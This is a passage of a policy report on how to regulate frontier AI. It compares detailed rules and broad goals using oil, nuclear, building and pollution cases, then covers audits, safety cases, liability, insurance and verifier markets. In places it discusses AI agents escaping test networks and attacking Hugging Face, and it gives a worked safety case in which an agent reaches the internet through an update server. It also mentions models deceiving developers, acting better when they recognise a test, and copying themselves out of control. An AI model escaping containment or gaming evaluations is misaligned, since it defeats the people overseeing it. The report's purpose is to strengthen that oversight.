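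A law could therefore use a compute threshold or a spending threshold, whichever a developer crosses first, and let a regulator add individual models below both. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats compute as an "initial filter", and catching some harmless models is acceptable if developers at first only have to notify the regulator and undergo a closer review. The European Commission's power to designate models comes closest to covering dangerous models below both thresholds, but officials have to learn about a model before they can designate it, and they may not learn about a cheap distilled model until it is already on sale.

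## How have detailed rules and broad goals fared in other hazardous industries?

Governments have regulated oil platforms, nuclear plants, buildings and chemical factories for decades, sometimes with detailed rules and sometimes with broad goals, and both approaches have failed badly at times. The best evidence that a flexible rule worked comes from toxic pollution, which researchers can measure in pounds. The evidence on disasters is much weaker because disasters are rare and governments usually respond to one by changing several things at once.

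### Two oil disasters

In July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British part of the North Sea, and 167 people died. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the next shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. The platform had a system of written permits to keep each shift informed of what the last one had taken apart, but the crews weren't using it properly.

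Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. Until then, British law had mostly set detailed requirements, and inspectors checked that operators met them. Cullen recommended that each operator instead submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its platform was safe enough. He also recommended moving safety oversight from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production as well, to the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator of workplace safety. The government made both changes, so any later improvement in the safety of British platforms could be due to either one.

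The United States kept its detailed rules. These include a table on how to cement the lining of a well and a requirement that hydrogen sulfide warning signs have black lettering on bright yellow, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). A detailed rule works well for the signs because workers who move between platforms recognise them at once. A union official from the petrochemical industry told the Academy's committee that workers find detailed rules easier to understand.

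The American offshore drilling regulator's accident investigations and inspection records suggested that its rules did little to make operators communicate with contractors, analyse the hazards of each job or maintain equipment rigorously. In 2006 it proposed requiring every operator to run a safety management program. It had not finished the rule by April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig lost control of a well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died and about 5 million barrels of oil escaped. The rule came out six months later. Finishing the rule sooner might not have prevented the explosion, but the delay shows that a regulator can recognise a gap in its rules and still take years to fill it.

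The new rule required operators to analyse hazards, write procedures, train staff and investigate incidents. At first, operators could audit themselves. Regulators found that operators took more interest in documenting their programs than in using them, and tended to adopt standard programs that didn't fit their facilities. The government then required outside auditors, but it couldn't accredit them itself, so it gave that job to a centre run by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. Illinois and Congress may face a similar choice when they decide who is qualified to audit AI developers.

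US regulators require pipeline operators to write their own plans for keeping pipes intact. After major accidents exposed serious flaws in some of these plans, regulators specified in increasing detail what a plan must contain.

Management rules also need a different kind of inspector. In 2016, the offshore regulator's inspectors, who numbered about 120, carried out more than 20,000 inspections, an average of nearly 170 each even if they always worked alone. They worked from a checklist, and visits usually lasted a few hours. To judge whether an operator has found all its significant hazards, an inspector has to understand the whole operation, which many had never needed to do. The regulator also struggled to recruit engineers because oil companies paid much more.

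Death figures don't show whether the British or the American system is safer. The United States averaged nearly four offshore deaths a year from 2009 to 2016, about a third of them from Deepwater Horizon, while Britain averaged about 0.7 a year from 2007 to 2015. But the United States had about 2,100 installations and Britain about 260, so the American rate was lower, at roughly 1.9 deaths a year per 1,000 installations compared with 2.7. Many American platforms are small and have workers aboard for only part of the day, which lowers the American rate. The British figures also understate deaths because they leave out helicopter crashes. The National Academy of Sciences did not try to rank the two systems.

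Waiting for enough data to tell whether a rule works could take decades. Suppose an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, and a new rule halves the rate. The chance of ten years without a disaster rises from about 61% to 78%, so a disaster-free decade is only weak evidence that the rule worked. It would take about 60 years without a disaster before the chance of such a run at the old rate fell below 5%.

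### What nuclear caution may have cost

Safety rules can cause more deaths than they prevent if they make a product too expensive to compete with more dangerous alternatives. Winter and Bullock (2026) suggest in *Radical Optionality* that this happened with nuclear power. They say regulation stopped it from competing on cost, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result.

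To estimate such a number, researchers have to work out how much more nuclear power companies would have built under lighter rules, which fuels it would have replaced, and how many people those fuels kill per unit of electricity. The amount of nuclear power is the hardest to estimate. American construction costs rose steeply in the 1970s and 1980s, when regulators were changing the requirements for plants already half built. But interest rates were also high, and utilities kept ordering new designs instead of repeating one. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise to blame on safety rules, partly because the causes overlap. If a new rule stops work for a year, that year's interest on the construction loan could count as a cost of the rule or of borrowing.

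Even if everyone agreed on that share, the number of deaths would remain uncertain. Suppose a nuclear plant costs $5 billion, and a utility will build a coal plant instead if the nuclear one costs more than $4 billion. If safety rules account for $500 million of the cost, the utility would have chosen coal even without them, so the rules caused none of the coal plant's pollution. If they account for $1.5 billion, they caused all of it. A full estimate would also subtract the deaths from nuclear accidents that the rules prevented.

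The argument is more about how strict the rules were than how detailed they were. A regulator could have imposed the same burden with a broad goal, such as a very low limit on the chance of an accident. Nuclear power is therefore a warning that strict rules of either kind can harm people who appear in no accident report. A law that delayed a useful medical AI system could do the same. Winter and Bullock still expect that a truly transformative AI system would need some regulation, and they want governments to spend heavily on expertise before committing to detailed rules.

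### New Zealand's leaking homes

The best-known failure of flexible rules happened in New Zealand. In the early 1990s the country replaced most of its detailed building rules with a performance-based code. Outside walls had to keep out damaging moisture, for example, but builders could choose how. Many put up houses with narrow eaves and plaster-like walls that had no gap behind them for water to drain. Many also used untreated timber frames. Rain got in, the walls couldn't dry and the timber rotted. The defects affected tens of thousands of homes and cost billions of New Zealand dollars.

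The goal was reasonable, but nobody could tell at the final inspection whether a wall would still be dry in ten years. Council inspectors and private certifiers had to judge unfamiliar materials from drawings and a few site visits. By the time the leaks appeared, many of the building companies had closed, so owners and local councils bore much of the cost. Parliament passed a building law in 2004 that tightened checks and introduced licences for builders, and officials brought back requirements for treated timber.

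The code wasn't the only cause. Officials had separately relaxed the standard for timber, and the fashion for houses without eaves would have caused some leaks under any code. Vancouver had a similar crisis with leaking apartment buildings at about the same time, under a more prescriptive code. Both places had a wet climate and walls that couldn't dry out. Still, treated timber was cheap and known to work, and New Zealand's builders had used it for decades. A simple rule that required it would have limited the damage.

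### Factories that had to write a plan

In 1989, Massachusetts passed a law to reduce the use of toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace it to a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn, which many residents blamed on contamination. Campaigners seemed likely to win a ban on many chemicals, so industry negotiated a milder law. Each plant had to study how it used toxic chemicals, plan how to use less, and get a state-authorised planner to certify the plan. Plants didn't have to carry out their plans, so the law required less of them than California now requires of AI developers, which must follow their own frameworks.

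Fourteen states adopted laws of this kind. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested the laws' effects using data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants that were required to plan reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by changing a process to produce less waste.

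This is much stronger evidence than the offshore record because it covers thousands of plants and compares those under the laws with those outside them. A nationwide trend, such as cheaper clean technology, would have affected both groups. But states choose whether to pass such laws, and a state that passes one may also have more determined campaigners or stricter inspectors. Measuring by total weight also gives a pound of a mild irritant the same importance as a pound of a potent poison.

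The companies reported the figures themselves to a national register called the Toxics Release Inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from changes in reporting, although Bennear also found that plants changed what they did to prevent pollution.

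The gain from planning may also shrink over time. A plant will probably make the cheapest changes first, and each wasteful process it finds leaves fewer to find later. Frontier developers may be different, because each new model can bring new hazards.

Studies of environmental management systems, which many companies adopt voluntarily, have had mixed results. Coglianese and Nash report that car assembly plants with such systems released no less toxic pollution than those without, and that British facilities with such systems kept better records but had no fewer accidents. Most of the other studies they cite found that companies with these systems did better, but companies that volunteer may already care more about pollution. The wood products company Louisiana-Pacific cut its waste after it introduced a system, but it introduced the system after the government sued it over air pollution,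 and the lawsuit may have prompted the cuts.

### When plans work better than instructions

Coglianese and Lazer concluded that management-based rules suit industries where firms differ widely and regulators struggle to measure results. Food processing is their clearest example. American meat inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which revealed dirt and disease but not most bacteria. In 1996, the government began requiring meat and poultry companies to identify the steps where they could control contamination, set a limit for each and record whether they kept to it. A sausage factory and a chicken plant could set different limits. Officials could read the records, take their own samples and act against a company whose plan was inadequate. Coglianese and Crum cite later research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after such rules took effect.

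Frontier AI fits only half of this description. Results are hard to monitor, because a regulator can't directly measure how much a developer has reduced the chance of a catastrophe. But frontier developers work in much the same way, so a regulator that knew the right method could prescribe it for all of them. The case for letting developers choose their own methods therefore depends on how little anyone knows about what works, and it will weaken as knowledge improves.

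Coglianese and Crum, who favour management-based rules for AI as a whole, compare such rules to a leash rather than a guardrail, because a leash needs someone to hold it. Under such rules, a company would document what its system is for and how it might fail, test the system, and keep looking for problems after release. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review might have prevented a death in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving test car hit a woman crossing a road at night. A reviewer who read the company's plan might have asked for more tests in the dark, though a weak reviewer might have missed the gap too.

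They would also vary the strictness of the duty. A company with a record of trouble might need the regulator's approval for its plan, while others would not. They accept prescriptive rules where the problem and the remedy are both clear, such as a rule that a chatbot give crisis line details when someone asks how to harm themselves. But they warn against rules that aim at the wrong thing. If a law banned developers from using data on race, a model could still discriminate through postcodes, and the developer might no longer be able to detect it. This sensibly extends the earlier research, but the measured benefits they cite come from regulating pollution and food.

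### How far frontier AI resembles these industries

The more successful of these rules dealt with familiar dangers. A meat company knows which bacteria to look for, and an oil company knows that gas can ignite. AI developers know some dangers nearly as well, including the theft of model weights and, since July 2026, the escape of agents from badly isolated tests. They know much less about how a model might deceive its developer over months, or what it would do if it no longer needed people. A plan can require a company to search for such failures, but nobody can check the search against a list of past cases.

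AI also changes much faster. A deepwater oil project can take ten years or more to start producing, so a regulator has time to study the design, whereas a frontier AI developer may release several models in a year. American regulators struggled to keep offshore rules up to date even at the oil industry's slower pace, and New Zealand's building certifiers struggled with new types of wall.

AI has few experienced inspectors, but it also needs fewer than offshore oil does. There are only a handful of developers, so a regulator could station a team at each one for months, which the offshore regulator could never do for 2,000 platforms. The pilot review of OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research suggests that some of the necessary skill already exists outside the companies. The government would have to compete with the companies to hire these people, and the pay gap is probably wider than in oil.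 Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That may be true, but the offshore experience suggests that judging a plan well takes more skill than working through a checklist. A flexible law with no money for staff could therefore leave regulators with neither detailed rules to enforce nor the skill to judge companies' plans.

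Small accidents are now common in AI, as OpenAI's disclosures after the Hugging Face attack showed. A regulator can learn a lot from them, but only if it hears about them. California's definition of a reportable incident may exclude many. The American offshore regulator arranged for a separate government statistics office to collect confidential, voluntary reports of near misses so that companies and officials could learn from them. AI developers could use a similar system.

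Unlike oil companies, AI developers can also copy a model and put it through the same simulated emergency thousands of times, without risking a life if the simulation is properly isolated. This could partly make up for the lack of a long accident record, except where a model recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would. Learning from small accidents also has limits. The offshore regulator found it hard to link minor incidents and violations to the risk of a major disaster, despite decades of records. Similarly, an AI developer that fixes every small escape may still learn little about a kind of failure that gives no early warning.

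## How can law hold developers to account without prescribing their methods?

A law can let developers choose their own safeguards and still make them answer for the results. It can require them to open their work to outsiders, argue in writing that a model is safe, pay for the harm they cause, or hire a licensed verifier. All of these requirements depend on someone outside the company who can tell a good safeguard from a bad one.

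### What an audit can show

Under a disclosure law, a developer publishes its safety plan and an auditor compares the plan with what the developer does. Employees can report problems the auditor misses. Officials, customers and investors can then put pressure on a careless developer.

Suppose a developer promises to run 40 tests of hacking skill on every model before release. An auditor checks the logs for the last six models and finds that one was released after only 25 tests. The public usefully learns that the developer broke its promise. But if the developer had run all 40 tests on all six models, the auditor would have approved, even if none of the tests resembled a real attack. To judge whether the testing plan is adequate, the auditor needs something from outside the company, such as an independent standard, a record of past failures, or its own attempt to defeat the safeguards.

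Illinois's auditors will mostly check whether companies follow their own frameworks, but DLA Piper (2026) notes that they will also make recommendations. A good auditor might use these to point out that a plan is weak. CPA Practice Advisor's opinion column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* criticizes the law for not creating a license, register or disciplinary board for auditors. They need only follow accepted auditing standards, have relevant experience and share no financial interest with the developer.

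Published plans also tend to leave out how a company would decide what to do in an emergency. Mengesha points out that a policy can meet a company's internal standards and still fail in a real crisis, and proposes a public register of planned responses to hypothetical crises. In one scenario, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and the authority running the register would look for gaps between the plans. To discourage empty promises, a company might post a bond that it would lose if it did not act as promised. Officials would still have to judge whether the promised action was adequate.

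Whistleblowers can reveal things that never reach the company's records, such as a manager's instruction to skip a test. California's SB 53 gives its special protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contractor who finds a problem may have to rely on more general laws. AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, stops auditors from punishing employees who tell the state that the auditor has broken the rules for audits. But the statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), doesn't mention employees who think the audited model is dangerous. Legislators could fill both gaps by protecting anyone who works on a model, or on an audit of it, and reasonably believes that it poses a serious danger.

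### A safety case for one claim

A safety case, like those that operators of British oil platforms must submit, puts the burden on the developer to show that its safeguards are good enough. The developer makes a claim, breaks it into steps and gives evidence for each. Reviewers then look for an objection that would defeat the claim. The method suits AI because it lets a developer use any safeguard it can defend.

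In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to test its agents' hacking skill without repeating the attack on Hugging Face. It claims that no agent will reach a computer outside the test network during next month's tests.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The test machines have no outside connection | Engineers scan the network and find none | The machines get software updates from a server that is connected to the internet |
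| Agents cannot create a connection | An older model tries to escape 500 times and fails | The new model is more capable, or the older one did not try its hardest |
| Staff would stop an agent that got out of its own machine | Staff catch all 50 staged escapes | Fifty successes are too few to show that staff would never miss one |

The first step fails because an agent that took over the update server could reach the internet. The developer can fix this by disconnecting the server and scanning the network again. The objection to the second step is harder to answer because no other model is as capable as the new one, and the new one may behave differently if it recognises the test.

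In the third step, staff who missed 5.8% of escapes would still have a 5% chance of catching 50 in a row. At that miss rate, 20 independent attempts would have about a 70% chance of producing at least one successful escape. To rule out a miss rate above 1% with the same confidence, the developer would need about 300 drills without a miss. Even then it would have shown only that escape was unlikely, so it should make that weaker claim.

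As models improve, developers will have to rely on safety arguments that are harder to test. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts these arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model can be trusted not to cause one, or that other trustworthy AI systems have assessed it as safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it stops working once the model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a highly capable model is trustworthy.

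The main danger is that the people who write a safety case already believe its conclusion. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards open, and the independent adviser had endorsed their work without reading the reports.

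A regulator can reduce this danger by appointing a team whose only job is to refute the case and requiring the developer to publish the team's objections with its own replies. Developers should also have to reopen the case whenever they change the model or learn that one of their assumptions was wrong. The Nimrod's adviser was formally independent, so a regulator also has to check that reviewers do the work.

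### Negligence, strict liability and empty pockets

Courts can hold a developer responsible for harm without approving its methods in advance. Under negligence, victims must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their losses. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

Under negligence, as under any duty of reasonable care, a court has to judge the developer's precautions. Strict liability avoids this by making developers liable however careful they were, which also gives them a reason to look for precautions that courts don't yet know about. But they would have to pay for some accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, which might discourage useful work. Victims would still have to prove which model caused the damage, and a court would have to decide how much of the blame belonged to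 a user who had misused it.

Neither rule works well if the company can't pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and a $250 million precaution would cut this to 1%. The precaution prevents $1 billion of expected damage, so it is worthwhile for society. The table compares what the company would expect to pay if it can cover all the damage and if it has only $10 billion.

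| Rule and assets | Company's cost with the precaution | Company's cost without it | Takes the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, can pay $50 billion | $750 million | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| Strict liability, can pay $10 billion | $350 million | $300 million | No |
| Negligence, can pay $10 billion, victims always prove fault | $250 million | $300 million | Yes |
| Negligence, can pay $10 billion, victims prove fault half the time | $250 million | $150 million | No |

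Under strict liability, the company with $10 billion saves only $200 million by cutting the risk, because it could not pay the other $40 billion of damage. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Negligence gives it a stronger incentive if courts can reliably spot carelessness, since a careful company then pays no damages. That advantage disappears if victims often fail to prove their case. Strict liability is therefore better suited to harms that a developer could pay for, while catastrophes require further measures.

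Senators Hawley and Durbin have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products so that people could bring product-liability claims for harm those systems cause (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The bill mixes the two approaches. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that victims could sue over a faulty design, a failure to warn, a broken express warranty, or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous when the developer deployed it. A design claim can depend on whether the developer had a reasonable alternative, in which case a court would again have to judge technical choices. The reference to deployment could also exclude unreleased models, such as one of those that attacked Hugging Face.

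Existing hacking law doesn't fit that attack well either. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that judges have begun to apply the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 to disputes about AI agents. The Act covers access to a protected computer "without authorization", which describes the break-in. But its main offences require somebody to act knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. The Act lets some victims sue for damages, but not over negligent software design.

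Two bills proposed in 2026, the CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act, deal with liability for hacking by AI agents. To help a victim like Hugging Face, such a law must hold somebody responsible even if no person intended the break-in, and must cover agents that escape during tests. It should also distinguish a developer that loses control of its own agents from a customer who tells an agent to break into a rival's network. The developer is the obvious one to pay in the first case, but the customer should carry most of the blame in the second unless the developer made the crime unreasonably easy. Even when a developer is liable, it can't pay more than it has.

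### When insurers improve safety

A legislature could respond by making developers buy insurance. If the company in the example had to insure against the full $50 billion, an insurer that could see whether the company had taken the precaution would charge at least $500 million if it had and $1.5 billion if it hadn't. The company would then spend $250 million on the precaution to save $1 billion on its premium.

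If the insurer couldn't tell whether the company was careful, it would charge the same price either way, and the company would save nothing by being careful. This could leave the public worse off than if the company had no insurance. Under strict liability, an uninsured company with $10 billion would take the precaution if it cost $150 million, because doing so would save it $200 million. With full insurance at a fixed price, it would not. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard.

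Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out when insurers are likely to reduce harm despite moral hazard. The first requirement is that companies are taking too little care, which may be because they couldn't pay for the damage, expect a government bailout, feel pressed by competitors or are overconfident. Insurance helps less where customers already punish dangerous products by going elsewhere. Trout therefore expects it to help most with catastrophes that hit people outside the market, who can't punish the company by taking their business away.

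Insurers also need the means and the motive to make their customers safer. They can inspect a company, charge it more for bad practices, refuse to cover it, leave it to pay part of each loss, or fund safety research. Whether they use these methods depends on the kind of risk, the company they insure, the type of insurer and the structure of the insurance market. Some insurers have enforced private safety codes and lobbied for stricter laws. Others have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply only superficially and hide information that might help a plaintiff.

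For frontier AI, Trout recommends compulsory insurance against the catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude. One specialist insurer would cover the few major developers, who would ideally own it together as a mutual. As a monopoly, the insurer would not be tempted to lower its standards to win business, and the members of a mutual have a reason to watch one another because they share the losses. The law would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because they would leave the risk with that company. Trout also finds that insurance works best when the law makes one party responsible without proof of fault. The market is unlikely to produce the specialist insurer by itself, so legislators would have to require it.

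Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in AI insurance, although it didn't fund the research. The proposed mutual might go easy on its members, who would all benefit from low premiums until something went wrong. If a single insurer misjudged a danger, it would do so for every developer. Insurers also have no long record of AI catastrophes to use in setting prices, so they would have to rely on tests and expert opinion, as a regulator would.

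American nuclear operators already share losses in a similar way. Each site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and after a larger accident every reactor's owner must contribute to a common fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. The law limits the operators' liability to about that amount, so the public still bears the risk of a worse accident. Any insurance for AI would also have a limit, and payments could not make up for a catastrophe that killed most of the people they were meant to compensate.

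### California's market for verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes another way to get expert oversight. The government would set the outcome it wanted and license private regulators that could show how they would achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one and obey its rules. Developers could switch regulators, so the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would check their results and take away the licences of those that failed.

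This would let experts update the rules without waiting for a legislature. But like any performance-based rule, it needs an outcome that officials can measure, and self-driving car crashes are easier to measure than AI catastrophes.

California's SB 813 began quite close to this idea. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have had the Attorney General license private bodies for three years at a time. These bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certification from any that no longer met their requirements. If someone sued over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and an equally strong reason to choose the least demanding certifier.

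Newsom signed a much weaker bill on September 9, 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show their qualifications and describe their proposed tests and methods. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical experts and stay independent of the companies they assess. It must also decide when to suspend or remove an organization, for reasons such as dishonest reports, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. It will consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each approved organization will report on its methods every year.

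No developer has to hire an auditor. The presumption of reasonable care is gone, and an audit performed to a recognised standard is now only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. An earlier version that the California State Assembly analysed also counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as audits, but the enacted law counts only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 and AB 1405, which IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) calls "landmark" laws, together regulate the supply of auditors without requiring developers to use them.

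AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct this kind of audit without registering with the same agency. Registration requires a fee, a description of the auditor's methods and other information, but no examination. Auditors must use people with the necessary skills and follow recognised standards where suitable ones exist. They may not audit their own work or accept a job that would compromise their independence. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of these requirements by following their profession's own rules.

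The auditor's report has to list the problems it found, the fixes it recommends and any important evidence it could not get. That last item would show readers how much the audit missed, but CalMatters reports that the statute only requires the auditor to give the report to the company, not to publish it or send a copy to the state. A serious warning could therefore stay inside the company unless another law required its disclosure or a whistleblower revealed it.

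### Will developers choose the easiest verifier?

The record of credit-rating agencies is the best reason to worry about verifiers that compete for customers. These agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, and the borrowers usually pay for the ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take a bundle of mortgages to several agencies and choose the most favourable rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

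This alone doesn't prove that the agencies were trying to please customers, because they also relied on poor forecasts of house prices. Two other studies make it harder to blame forecasts alone. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares ratings from Moody's, which began charging borrowers in 1970, with those from Standard & Poor's, which did so in 1974. Between those dates, Moody's gave higher ratings on average. Once Standard & Poor's also charged borrowers, its ratings rose to match. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as competition from a third agency, Fitch, grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults.

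AI verifiers would face the same pressure, and perhaps more of it. Suppose a verifier's only clients are five frontier developers, each paying $4 million a year. If it fails one developer's model and that developer switches to another verifier, it loses a fifth of its income. SB 813 forbids approved organizations from making their fees depend on the result of an assessment, but a verifier could still worry about losing next year's contract. AB 1405 bars individual auditors from seeking a job with the developer during the audit. The legislature dropped a rule in an earlier draft that would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards.

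Lenient AI verifiers would also be harder to catch than lenient credit rating agencies. Enough bonds default each year to expose an agency that rates them too generously, but a verifier could approve dangerous models for years before one caused a catastrophe. Concern for its reputation may not keep a verifier honest if nobody can tell how good its work is.

A better arrangement is to stop developers from choosing who checks them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal levels as legal. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had a second team repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely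 report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

A state could do the same for AI by collecting fees from all the developers, assigning a verifier to each and moving the verifiers around every few years. The Gujarat study changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment would be enough without the repeat measurements. Repeat measurements will be harder to copy for AI, because a second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney and expect a similar number, but two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. A state could at least have government experts repeat a sample of the tests and read the evidence that a verifier relied on. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the experts could do this for every developer each year.

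## How specific should the rules be, and when should they tighten?

A government that regulates AI early has to guess what the dangers will be. If it waits until they are clear, companies and customers may depend on the technology so heavily that changing it is slow and expensive. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980.

The speed of AI progress makes the dilemma worse. In California, 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the day its replacement, SB 53, took effect. IFP, a Washington think tank, cites data suggesting that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown almost tenfold in those 23 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time nearer four months,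 which would mean growth of more than fortyfold. Longer tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous, but a law written for the models of February 2024 would have applied to very different models by the time it took effect.

Officials are also bad at anticipating this kind of growth. Winter and Bullock note that for over a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off, while the industry grew by about 25% a year. At that rate solar power doubled roughly every three years, and the AI task lengths in IFP's data have doubled about five times as fast.

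A mistake in an early law can be as hard to undo as a widely adopted technology. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became federal law in 2023. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September 2026, eleven bills from Representative Obernolte's AI package had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, a process Obernolte called "frustratingly slow".

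### Principles first, under close supervision

Schuett and colleagues proposed in 2024 that lawmakers begin with broad duties, such as keeping the risks from frontier AI at an acceptable level. Regulators would closely monitor how developers met those duties and quickly build their own expertise. As good practices emerged, regulators would turn them into specific rules.

A broad duty requires a developer to deal even with dangers that officials haven't thought of. By supervising the developer, officials learn which practices work, and they need to know this before they can write good rules. Schuett and colleagues envision intensive supervision, in which developers might have to submit a safety case before each release, and regulators might work permanently in developers' offices and could order a company to change its practices. Without such supervision, each company would decide for itself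 what "acceptable" meant.

The American state laws don't follow this plan. California, for example, imposes neither the broad duty nor the close supervision.

Rules can also become less specific with time, as American nuclear regulation did. But Schuett and colleagues point out that the US military had developed nuclear technology, so the government began with more expertise than the industry. In AI, the companies know more than the government.

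### Seven assumptions, two years later

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice and accept that more detailed rules might be better if any of them is wrong.

First, they assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly. This is less true of hacking since AI agents broke into Hugging Face, but it is still true of AI systems that do AI research. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests show capabilities growing faster since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no acceleration as of August 2026.

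The second assumption still holds. Many safety practices are new and unproven, including those for protecting model weights against the most capable attackers and for showing that a highly capable model can be trusted.

Third, they assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, because developers have unrestricted access to their models and can pay researchers more. That may be right, but outsiders have been good at finding flaws in safeguards, as METR and Redwood Research were at OpenAI.

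The fourth assumption is that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since loosened their promises, which supports this assumption. But Schuett and colleagues admit they don't know whether it favours broad principles or detailed rules. A self-interested company will interpret a broad principle to suit itself and look for loopholes in a detailed rule.

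Fifth, regulators are assumed to lack expertise and information, and in the United States they still do. CAISI had no formal authorization from Congress in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Winter and Bullock say its British counterpart receives about ten times as much funding. The House draft released that month would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, and IFP recommends at least $84 million.

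The sixth assumption, and the least certain of the seven, is that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. American offshore inspectors found it hard to judge oil companies' plans, and the government's first interventions in AI offer little reassurance. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI says the administration has been stopping releases on "unspecified criteria". If officials can't say what would make a model acceptable, developers and future rule-writers can't learn much from their decisions.

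Finally, they assume that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. This is true of the few leading companies, which are large and can afford lawyers. It will be less true if fixed compute thresholds come to cover many smaller developers.

Supervision is therefore the plan's weakest point. Most of the assumptions still support broad duties for now, but these do little good if the officials enforcing them can't recognise bad safety practices.

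### Two practices, two answers

Schuett and colleagues would set the level of detail separately for each practice, based on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what reduces it, how much companies need legal certainty, and whether companies' interests match the public's. To decide which body should write the details, they ask who has the expertise, how often the rule will need to change, whether the body's own interests might distort the rule, and whether anyone can oversee that body. The table applies some of these questions to two practices, using their analysis and later events.

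| Question | Securing model weights | Testing for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Do experts understand the risk? | Well for ordinary theft, less well for attacks specific to AI | Fairly well for hacking, poorly for deception |
| Do they know what works? | Partly, from long experience of computer security | Often not, because the best method differs between models |
| Do companies want the same result as the public? | Partly, since a thief takes the company's own property | Less so, since a bad result can delay a release |
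| Who knows most? | Security agencies and developers | Developers, with a few outside testers |
| How often will the rule need to change? | As attackers' methods change | Perhaps with every generation of models |

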